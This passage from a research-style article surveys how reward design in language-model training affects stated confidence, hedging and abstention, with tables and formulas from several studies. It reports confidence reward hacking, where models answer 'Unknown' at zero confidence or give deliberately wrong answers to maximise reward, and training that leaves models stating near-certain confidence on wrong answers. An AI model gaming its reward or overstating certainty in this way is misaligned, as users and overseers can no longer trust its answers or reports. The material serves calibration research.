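If half of the first 20 answers were wrong, someone who followed Marvin's wording would have chosen well in 75% of those rounds in either group. The overconfident group did about that well and the underconfident group did worse, so too much hedging also led to worse choices. The underconfident group later recovered completely, but the overconfident group was still making mistakes in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording had become reliable.

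Seeing false certainty also made people less likely to heed the remaining hedges. The overconfident group relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first setting, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. In their first 20 rounds, a third of the answers with a strengthener were wrong, which is close to the 32% of plain statements that are wrong after training in the opening example.

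The groups were small, all the participants were in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring 20%. The lasting effect was also measured in a game with immediate feedback. Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot never find out, so they would probably lose trust more slowly and act on more errors in the meantime.

### Cause, common cause or cover

The evidence doesn't suggest that losing hedges makes internal confidence less calibrated. The multiple-choice tests measure the probability of the answer, usually before the model has written any hedge or strengthener. An opening without hedges could still make the model more committed to what follows. The model's bias towards answers in its own turn makes this conceivable, but none of these studies tested it.

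It is more plausible that a loss of calibration reduces hedging, since a model whose answer probabilities have sharpened might hedge less because it is internally more certain. But if that were the main cause, the two changes should be similar in size, and they aren't. For Llama 3.1 8B on school science, stated confidence rose by 41 points while the calibration of token probabilities hardly moved. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, the ECE of token probabilities jumped from 4.4% to 21.3%, but stated confidence rose by only 9 points. These are stated scores, and hedges might follow internal confidence more closely, but the loose link that Liu and Cohan found gives no reason to expect it.

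A common cause fits this pattern better. Preference training amplifies whatever the reward favours, which can include both plain wording over hedged wording and one answer over another. The first preference removes hedges, and the second sharpens the answer probabilities. A weaker KL penalty should strengthen both effects, so models that lose one kind of calibration will often lose the other. But the reward gap between plain and hedged wording is separate from the gap between answers. A developer's data can have a large gap for one and a small gap for the other, which would explain why Llama and Qwen differ. Reinforcement learning can also sharpen probabilities with no preferences involved.

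This explanation is an inference. None of the studies here counts hedges and measures internal calibration in the same checkpoints before and after preference training, so nobody has shown that hedging and calibration decline together, or by how much.

A model that hedges less may also still have information about its uncertainty. This is the most hopeful possibility, because that information is easier to bring back if training has not erased it. Rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature partly restores calibration, which suggests that some of the information remains. But Xiao and colleagues' models still had calibration errors of 6 to 11 points after this correction, which suggests that hidden information is not the full explanation.

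Correcting the probabilities doesn't by itself correct the text. A user will still read "It's Nouakchott", even if a developer can see the doubt in the corrected probabilities. Suppose training has left a model with a 1% chance of opening with a hedge. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 would raise that to about 14%, but for right and wrong answers alike, and it would make the rest of the text more erratic. A plain opening would also still be more likely than a hedge, because a temperature above 1 moves the odds towards even but never reverses them.

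## What happens when the reward checks answers instead of taking preferences?

Models can become overconfident without any preference labels. In maths and coding, an automatic checker often marks each answer, so no rater or reward model reacts to the wording. Stated confidence still rose in the most detailed runs of this kind, and one model mostly stopped saying it couldn't answer.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

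The simplest checking reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so guessing earns more than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, credit this point to Adam Kalai and colleagues, who also applied it to tests that score only accuracy. A rater who spots an error might prefer "I don't know" to the wrong answer, but a correctness reward scores them the same.

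Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 30% of a set of hard questions, and its guesses would be right 25% of the time. Guessing then earns 0.25 more reward on average than abstaining. Without a KL penalty, the share of abstentions follows the log-odds path described earlier, falling from 30% to 5.5% at $t=8$ and 0.8% at $t=16$. If guesses were right only 1% of the time, the log-odds would move 25 times more slowly. Abstention should therefore last longest on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly, unless the developer penalises wrong answers or rewards abstention.

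### Why hedges can drift

A correctness reward gives "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" the same score, provided the checker can find the answer in both. In contrast, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested nearly always preferred the plain version of an answer to a hedged version of the same answer.

In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor. The share of right answers that contain a hedge therefore stays the same, and the share of all answers that contain a hedge changes only because accuracy changes.

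Real training can change hedging in other ways. Sampling noise pushes its frequency up or down at random, and the reward doesn't correct the drift. Hedging may also decline if a model's hedged answers to a question are wrong more often than its plain ones. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it then lowers the probability of the hedge along with the wrong answer. In the "I am Alice" experiment, an extreme case, the reward covered only correct answers, but the opening phrase that accompanied them spread to almost every response.

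### Six runs with a correctness reward

Tan and colleagues had three small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from two maths collections, BigMath and DeepMath, and from HotpotQA, in which the model answers from ten short texts. For a harder version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the ten texts, which left about a third of the questions without either of the texts that contained the answer.

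The table compares the two Qwen models before and after training with the plain correctness reward. Average confidence is accuracy minus the paper's calibration bias, and AUC measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 25.0% → 67.4% | 95.2% → 99.1% | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | 16.3% → 42.4% | 92.7% → 99.2% | 0.57 → 0.50 |
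| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 43.6% → 65.7% | 90.0% → 99.2% | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5, harder HotpotQA | 27.9% → 42.0% | 81.1% → 96.7% | 0.65 → 0.53 |
| Qwen 3, harder HotpotQA | 31.5% → 43.7% | 74.9% → 81.4% | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath | 32.7% → 45.3% | 85.9% → 90.7% | 0.68 → 0.72 |

The reward did not depend on the confidence score, but average confidence rose in all six runs. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in five of them because accuracy rose faster, so training would seem to have improved calibration if you looked only at the gap. Qwen 2.5's scores ended up almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Llama model that Leng and colleagues trained against an ordinary reward model also ended up stating about 99% confidence on average, although that reward model favoured high scores.

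Stated confidence likely rises, even though the reward ignores it, because the confidence scores carried a little information at the start. Suppose that, on a given question, attempts that state 100 are right 30% of the time and attempts that state 90 are right 25% of the time. Stating 100 then goes with an extra 0.05 of reward on average. Because the reward never penalizes a confident error, the habit can keep growing until almost every answer states 100 and the score no longer helps tell right answers from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation or report how confidence and accuracy were related within single questions.

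### Eight rewards from overconfident to underconfident

Tan and colleagues also made the reward depend on the stated confidence $c$, with one formula for right answers and another for wrong ones. Under the scheme they call Brier-1, a right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc-c^2$$

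which is highest when $c=p$. Honest confidence is therefore the best policy, and the cost of stating anything else is $(c-p)^2$.

Other formulas also reach their maximum at $c=p$ but treat errors in the two directions differently. For example, the Brier-log hybrid gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with near-total confidence is extremely expensive. These are the costs when the true chance of being right is 60%:

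| Reward | Cost of stating 80% | Cost of stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Tan and colleagues arrange these rewards on a scale and fill the gaps with two families of rewards, each adjusted by a parameter $k$. As $k$ grows, Overconfidence-$k$ moves from Brier-1 towards correctness-only, and Underconfidence-$k$ moves from Brier-1 towards the hybrid. Correctness-only is at the overconfident end because it is the limit of Overconfidence-$k$, although on its own it favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

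The next table gives the calibration bias after training, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model was overconfident.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5, harder HotpotQA | Qwen 3, harder HotpotQA | Qwen 3, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | −32 | −57 | −33 | −55 | −38 | −45 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | −18 | −8 | −33 | −23 | −33 | −10 |
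| Overconfidence-4 | −4 | −1 | −13 | −1 | −21 | −19 |
| Overconfidence-1 | −2 | +3 | −16 | −12 | −14 | −27 |
| Brier-1 | −2 | +1 | −12 | −6 | −15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | −2 | −2 | −12 | −8 | −14 | −35 |
| Underconfidence-4 | +4 | +4 | −11 | −6 | −16 | −7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | −1 | +3 | −11 | −5 | −18 | −6 |

Correctness-only left the model most overconfident in every column, and Overconfidence-1000, which hardly penalises a wrong score, left it second most overconfident in five of the six. The results for the other six rewards are too close together to confirm the predicted order. On the harder HotpotQA questions, for example, Qwen 2.5 was better calibrated under Overconfidence-4 than under any reward on the underconfident side. Tan and colleagues report a similar overall trend for Gemma, which they trained only on those questions. So there is good evidence that even a modest penalty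 for misstating confidence removes much of the overconfidence, but weaker evidence that the exact formula matters.

Tan and colleagues point out one exception, Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where bias varies irregularly along the scale. They attribute this to a high rate of badly formatted responses, which lowered accuracy. The figures fit that explanation. Average confidence was between 77% and 81% under all seven rewards that depend on confidence, while accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%, so the differences in bias came almost entirely from accuracy.

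### Guessing and giving up

The harder HotpotQA questions also directly test the guessing argument. When both useful texts were missing, Qwen 3 declined to answer 27% of the time before training, according to an AI judge. It declined 6% of the time after training with the correctness reward and 25% after training with Brier-1. A second judge counted more refusals, but the pattern was the same.

Accuracy on these questions was 21% after correctness-only training and 19% after Brier-1. Roughly, 19 extra attempts per 100 questions produced two to three extra right answers and about 16 wrong ones. The correctness reward still favored these attempts, because a guess with a 13% chance of being right earns 0.13 on average. Under Brier-1, the same guess stated with 13% confidence earns only $0.13^2$, or about 0.017, so the incentive to guess is much weaker.

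A reward can also encourage a model to give up, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. If the reward depends only on how well confidence matches the result, a model can answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Both rewards of this kind drove Qwen 2.5's accuracy to almost zero. Brier-2, which doubles the penalties in Brier-1, allows a subtler version. An honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative below 50%, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. On the harder HotpotQA questions, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when the useful texts were present and from 21% to 10% when both were missing. On DeepMath it fell to zero.

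### Why rewarded answers become more predictable

Some of the sharpening may happen whatever the source of the reward. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* reports a steady fall in first-token entropy, and its explanation doesn't depend on what the reward measures. But the result came from training a 2.8-billion-parameter model against ArmoRM, a reward model, so it isn't direct evidence about answer checking.

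A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, which its output layer uses to score each possible next token. When training rewards an answer, it adjusts the output layer to raise the scores of that answer's tokens. Because most texts have similar features, the adjustment also raises those tokens' scores in many unrelated contexts. The average cosine similarity between the features of different texts (1 means that two lists point in the same direction) was 0.61 in this model and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The model mostly samples tokens it already favours, so these rewards make its probabilities more concentrated.

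This argument covers answers with a positive reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so below-average answers have the opposite effect, and the paper's proof doesn't show which effect is stronger. The measured fall in entropy suggests that concentration was stronger in this run.

The paper also links the fall to well-rewarded samples. After one epoch of training, first-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward half of the data and 2.44 for the low-reward half. But the paper doesn't give the entropy of each half before training, and answers to high-reward prompts may already have had more predictable openings. A stronger result is that the trained model's advantage over the starting model shrank when both could submit the best of several samples, so part of the gain from training came from more often writing answers the starting model could already write.

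### "Wait" and "hmm" in reasoning

Words of doubt in a reasoning trace can affect whether the final answer is right, so a reward for correct answers can change how often they appear. Kim and colleagues found that GRPO increased the number of these words in their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The number fell in Qwen3-8B, which had used more of them to start with. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B began with short answers and used more of these words after GRPO. GRPO seems to move the models towards a useful amount of checking, though three cases can't establish this.

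Self-distillation cut these words sharply. It trains a model to copy the confident manner of a model that can see the solution, but the trained model has to solve new problems without seeing the solution. On a 2024 competition test, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.0% under GRPO and fell by about 40% under self-distillation with the full solution.

Correct training examples don't prevent this. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, and its accuracy on the competition test fell from 55% to 20%, compared with 51% after training on 800 correct responses written without the solution. The responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the larger drop could be due to the loss of doubt, the loss of other reasoning steps, or both.

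Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO with a penalty for every use of ten words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", even in right answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than under self-distillation. This is better evidence that the words matter, but the list also includes "check" and "alternatively", which introduce further reasoning steps as well as express doubt.

Suppressing expressions of doubt isn't always harmful. On a set of chemistry questions with only six types of problem, self-distillation made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that these expressions matter most when the model faces unfamiliar problems.

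A model usually writes "wait" to question a step while it can still change course. The check that follows may resolve the doubt, so a trace can contain forty such words and still end in a well-founded answer. A hedge addressed to the reader, such as "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott", expresses doubt that remains after the model has its answer. Removing that hedge doesn't make the answer less likely to be right, so a correctness reward doesn't encourage the model to keep it. A rise in "wait" during training is therefore poor evidence that users will see more honest answers.

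### Are preference labels the only cause?

The runs by Tan and colleagues show that training without preference labels can still raise a model's stated confidence and stop it from admitting that it can't answer. In those runs, Qwen 2.5 was already overconfident before reinforcement learning began, stating between 81% and 95% confidence on questions that it got right less than half the time.

However, the starting versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Qwen 3 had already been trained to follow instructions. Their developers may have used preference data, in which case the correctness reward could have amplified a confident manner that preferences had introduced. In tests by Proskurina and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of only about 48%. The runs by Tan and colleagues don't show how a correctness reward would affect a model that starts at that level.

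The runs also measured confidence scores and abstention, which needn't change together with hedging phrases. Preference labels affect hedging phrases more directly, because a judge or reward model can mark down a hedge even when the answer is the same. A correctness reward can remove hedges only indirectly, through accuracy, chance or habits that spread from one kind of answer to another. A reward that checks answers can still lead to overconfident scores and guessing, but a consistent shift from hedges to plain statements is easier to explain by preferences.

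## Can the reward be changed so that wording follows what the model knows?

Changing the reward can make a model's confidence scores, and its choice between answering and saying "I don't know", depend more on whether it is right. The evidence is weaker for ordinary hedges, because the most successful methods train a number or an abstention and either leave the wording to another model or don't measure it. Several of these rewards can also overshoot, and one led a small model to say "I don't know" to every question.

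### Retraining the reward model on paired scores

Leng and colleagues traced inflated confidence scores to reward models that prefer a high score on almost any answer. Their method PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO begins. They take ordinary preference pairs and write out each answer twice, once with a random high score $h$ and once with a random low score $l$. They then fine-tune an existing reward model $R$ with the loss

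$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ turns a reward gap into a probability, as in DPO's loss. The first term falls when the reward model prefers the high score on the chosen answer, and the second falls when it prefers the low score on the rejected answer. A reward model that adds 2 points for a high score on both answers has a loss of 2.25. One that ignores the scores has a loss of 1.39, and one that adds 2 points for a high score on the chosen answer and for a low score on the rejected one has a loss of 0.25.

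To make confidence informative, PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high confidence in "chosen" answers and low confidence in "rejected" ones, using those labels as proxies for right and wrong. It needs no new labels, but errors in the existing ones carry over. If raters chose a fluent wrong answer, the reward model learns to prefer high confidence in it. Leng and colleagues also kept only pairs whose two answers had very different reward scores, so the reward model was trained on clear cases. And since each comparison is between a high confidence score and a low one, the loss doesn't train the reward model to distinguish an answer that deserves a 7 from one that deserves a 10.

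### Adjusting the reward during PPO

PPO-C, their other method, leaves the reward model as it is. When a prompt asks for a confidence score, the training code strips the score from the response and has the reward model judge the bare answer, which gives a reward $\hat r$. The code also keeps a running average of past rewards. With the stated score $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the policy receives

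$$r=\begin{cases}\hat r+\gamma & \text{if } \hat r \text{ is at or above the running average}\\ \hat r-\gamma & \text{if } \hat r \text{ is below it}\end{cases}\qquad \gamma=0.5\,|\hat r|\,(s-0.5)$$

An answer with a reward of 2 and a stated confidence of 0.9 has $\gamma=0.4$. Its adjusted reward is 2.4 if the original reward is above the running average and 1.6 if it is below. With a stated confidence of 0.1, the two adjusted rewards swap.

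Leng and colleagues report that both methods gave lower ECE and higher AUC than ordinary PPO for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, PPO-M cut Llama's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The models did about as well as before on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation.

PPO-C's formula has two weaknesses. The adjustment is a straight line in $s$, so the best score is usually 0 or 1. A model that thinks its answer has a 60% chance of beating the average does better to state 100% than 60%. The formula also multiplies by $|\hat r|$, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose half the answers have one reward and half have another, with the running average midway between them. The average adjustment per answer is then:

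| What the policy states | Rewards of 3 and 1 | Rewards of −1 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 on everything | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 out of 10 on everything | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 on the better answers, 0 on the worse | +0.50 | +0.50 |

A policy that can tell its better answers from its worse ones gains in both cases. One that can't will drift towards sounding certain about everything if the rewards are positive, and doubtful about everything if they are negative. The improvements in the experiments suggest that this drift was not the main effect there, but a developer using PPO-C with another reward model would benefit from checking where that model's zero point lies.

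Both methods act on stated scores. Neither changes how the reward model treats "I'm not sure, but" in an ordinary answer.

### Editing the reward model's final layer

*BIASREDUCER* does include hedging among the things it corrects. Liu and colleagues start from reward models with a weighted-sum output, $r=w\cdot h$, and train a small network to read seven attributes off the activations $h$: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each attribute they compute a direction $C$, the pattern of activations that varies with it, and change the weights to

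$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

This gives $w'\cdot C=(1-\lambda)\,w\cdot C$. At $\lambda=0.25$ the reward keeps three-quarters of its dependence on the attribute along that direction, and at $\lambda=1$ it keeps none. The edit closely resembles the one Fein and colleagues used against hedging penalties, but has an adjustable strength. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. Given a new dataset, the method then chooses at most four edits based on which attributes sway the scores, without seeing which answers people preferred.

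The hedging direction has the least evidence behind it. For confidence, Liu and colleagues used answers rewritten to sound more or less sure, which helped separate confidence from the features that accompany it. For hedging, they only measured the text of existing answers, so the direction may partly capture topic or length. In the three selections they report for one Skywork reward model, the method chose the confidence edit twice, both times at only $\lambda=0.25$, and never chose the hedging edit.

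Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers to 100 new prompts before GRPO training, after training with the original Mistral 7B reward model, and after training with the edited one.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
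| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The effect on padding is large for both policies. The sycophancy figures amount to a handful of answers each, so they are less secure.

The judge's instructions also covered unsupported confidence, defined as stating conclusions more firmly than the answer's own evidence or reasoning allows. Liu and colleagues publish the prompt but report no result for that attribute.

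An edit of this kind treats all hedges alike, so it can't make them more informative. At $\lambda=1$ it should leave hedging about where it was before preference training, assuming the whole penalty lies along the direction it removes. The search allows $\lambda$ up to 2, and above 1 the preference changes sign, so the edit can also overshoot. Liu and colleagues' method applied $\lambda=1.5$ to length in one case. If it applied the same value to a hedging penalty of −0.5, the reward gap would become +0.25, and at β = 0.25 the share of hedged answers would rise from 30% to 54%, on right and wrong answers alike.

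### Charging for wrong answers

Where a program can check the answers, developers can set the price of an error themselves. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a confidence target $p$ in the prompt, and want the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above $p$. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed such targets. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-p/(1-p)$ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering earns on average

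$$q-\frac{p}{1-p}(1-q)=\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ is above $p$, so the model should answer above the target and abstain below it.

| Target $p$ | Reward for a wrong answer | Average reward for answering at $q=0.6$ | At $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 75% | −3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 90% | −9 | −3.0 | 0 |

An earlier attempt at this, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put random targets in the prompts and trained with GRPO, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the target. He et al. reproduced the failure and found a cause in GRPO. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has only two different rewards, the result doesn't depend on how far apart they are. Most groups had one or two different rewards, and groups with all three (for right, wrong and abstained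 answers) became rarer during training.

Take eight answers to one question, six right and two wrong. The table shows how strongly GRPO pushes each answer up or down.

| Target | Standard GRPO: right | Wrong | Without the division: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +0.58 | −1.73 | +2.5 | −7.5 |

With the division, a wrong answer that loses 9 points has the same effect on training as one that loses 1, so He and colleagues drop the division and keep the subtraction.

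But the penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. At a target of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points. Groups with high targets then dominate the updates, and their number varies from batch to batch. In a run with the raw penalty, the model learned to distinguish the targets fairly early, but its abstention rate swung sharply.

To fix this, He and colleagues multiply all three rewards by $(1-p)^b$. This doesn't move the break-even point, since the average reward for answering becomes $(1-p)^{b-1}(q-p)$, which still changes sign at $q=p$. With $b=1$ the rewards are $1-p$, 0 and $-p$, so no penalty exceeds one point. But a run with $b$ fixed at 1 failed to separate the targets, probably because the rewards for right and wrong answers then always differ by exactly 1, whatever the target, so groups without an abstention again carry no information about $p$. The method they settled on, RLEC,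 raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives a strong signal at the start and smaller rewards at the end.

The RLEC experiments used base versions of Qwen3, trained on maths problems and HotpotQA questions and tested on eight benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% raised the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on models trained with a plain correctness reward, a fixed penalty or the earlier method. RLEC reduced ability only slightly. With a target of 0, meaning the model should answer everything, it got 57.4% of the questions right, compared with 58.2% after plain correctness training.

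The 81% is still below the 90% target, and the shortfall is much larger on factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the model was right less than 5% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 38 points below the target on average. The model was trained mainly to recognise doubtful maths, and it evidently still guessed at facts. He and colleagues also compute a utility score, which gives $1-p$ for a right answer, $-p$ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. The model scored −0.107 on SimpleQA Verified, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

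### When "I don't know" takes over

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested the opposite failure. They kept the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward $a$ for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected reward when $q$, the probability of being right, is above $(1+a)/2$. They trained two small instruction-tuned models with GRPO on medical exam questions that had four options plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

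| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

In the top row, both models stopped abstaining after training. This makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 no question is worth skipping.

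Granite answered no questions at 0.3, which was close to the best policy under the reward. It was right a little under half the time, so if it couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones, every question had a $q$ of about 47%. The best policy was then to answer every question at settings below the break-even point for 47% and none at settings above it. Qwen started with higher accuracy and kept answering more than half the questions. Compared with the untrained model, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. The tests had only about 100 questions, so any single figure could easily be off by several points.

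On open-ended maths problems, the same training did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers, so almost no group contained an example to reward. The starting share $h_0$ limits the effect of any preference in this way.

Jha and colleagues tried to get around this problem with supervised fine-tuning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%. In another version, following the R-Tuning method, they made "I don't know" the example answer for exactly the questions the model had got wrong. This did worse, though it seems better targeted. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the model abstained on 81% of the problems. It was right on 46% of the ones it still answered,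 the same rate as before training.

The reward doesn't explain that result. The fine-tuned model earned −0.22 per problem, while the version that skipped fine-tuning earned +0.32 under the same reward, because it answered every problem and its accuracy rose to 66%. Jha and colleagues think the fine-tuned model began reinforcement learning with "I don't know" in about 60% of its answers and could not recover. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which all eight abstain.

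These rewards can reduce confident errors, but they train the model to withhold doubtful answers rather than hedge them, because a hedged wrong answer gets the same score as an unhedged one.

### Brier rewards price every threshold at once

A Brier reward lets the model give its answer and say how far to trust it. It is closely related to the confidence targets. Suppose a model states confidence $c$, and take this as an agreement to answer under every target $p$ up to $c$ and to abstain under every higher one. In He and colleagues' utility score, an answered question is worth $y-p$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Adding this up over all the targets it accepted, and doubling it, gives

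$$2\int_0^c (y-p)\,dp = 2yc-c^2$$

This is the Brier-1 reward from the runs by Tan and colleagues, which gives a model the highest expected reward when it states its confidence honestly. RLCR, a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues that He and colleagues used for comparison, uses the same reward.

To compare the two, He and colleagues kept an RLCR answer when its stated confidence reached the target and otherwise counted it as an abstention. The table gives the utility score pooled over all eight benchmarks.

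| Model | Correctness reward | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Both methods beat the plain correctness reward, and neither is clearly better. The Brier reward, like RLEC, hardly affected how many questions the models could answer. But the larger RLCR model did no better than the correctness-trained one on SimpleQA Verified (−0.311 against −0.309), so its learned caution didn't carry over to hard factual questions.

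The smaller RLCR model may also have become too cautious. It got 93% of GSM8K right, yet its average shortfall against the ten targets was exactly 0.090. It would get that figure if it met every target up to 80% and never claimed 90% confidence, with an empty set of answers counted as zero accuracy. If so, the model had stopped expressing high confidence even on problems it nearly always solved. He and colleagues don't discuss this, and the figure has other possible explanations. They do report that the RLCR model they examined stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, though its prompt didn't require this.

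To see why blanket caution is tempting, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 60%.

| Policy | Average Brier reward | Average reward with a 75% target |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of everything, answers everything | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| States 60% on everything | 0.36 | 0 (abstains) |
| States 90% on one half and 30% on the other | 0.45 | 0.30 |

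Under the Brier reward, nearly two-thirds of the available gain comes from lowering every score to the same level, and the rest comes from giving different questions different scores. With the 75% target, saying "I don't know" to everything achieves two-thirds of the gain. A policy that first learns one habit for all questions will therefore pass through a stage where it is equally doubtful about all its answers. Its ECE would look excellent at that point, so a developer needs AUC or a similar measure to see whether the policy has also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

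All of these rewards need a way to check the answer. Where there is no answer key, a calibrated judge model may be enough. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on maths using their own company's judge model, which outputs a probability that an answer is correct. Accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, matching training on the answer key. But on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were right. A confidence target based on that judge would reward guesses too highly on the hardest questions. The paper compares accuracy and the judge's calibration, but doesn't test how confident the trained model sounds.

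### Rewarding agreement with the model's own confidence

A reward can also depend on how well the model's wording matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is true. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the *BIASREDUCER* one) do this in two stages, using reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF).

During the first stage, the policy writes an answer and attaches a confidence score to each sentence. The training code estimates an internal confidence for each sentence from repeated samples. A sentence counts as faithful if the two scores are close enough, and the answer's faithfulness $F$ is the share of faithful sentences. The total reward adds terms for accuracy, calibration against the truth and correct formatting.

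The "metacognitive" part is an extra incentive. The code also asks the policy to predict $F$, and computes

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F)^2$$

Training multiplies an answer's credit for faithfulness by $1+Z$ only if the answer is more faithful than its group's average. Suppose eight of ten sentences are faithful. A policy that predicted 0.8 has $Z=1$ and gets double credit, while one that predicted 0.3 has $Z=0.75$ and gets 1.75 times the credit. Like He and colleagues, the RLMF team left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

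In the second stage, a separate model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) rewrites the answer to include hedges. It receives candidate hedges that match each sentence's score, along with any instructions about audience and style.

The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness measure runs from 0 to 1. The Brier score here measures the gap between internal confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

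| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Same rewards without the bonus | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF, stated scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Same rewards without the bonus | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, stated scores | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
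| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

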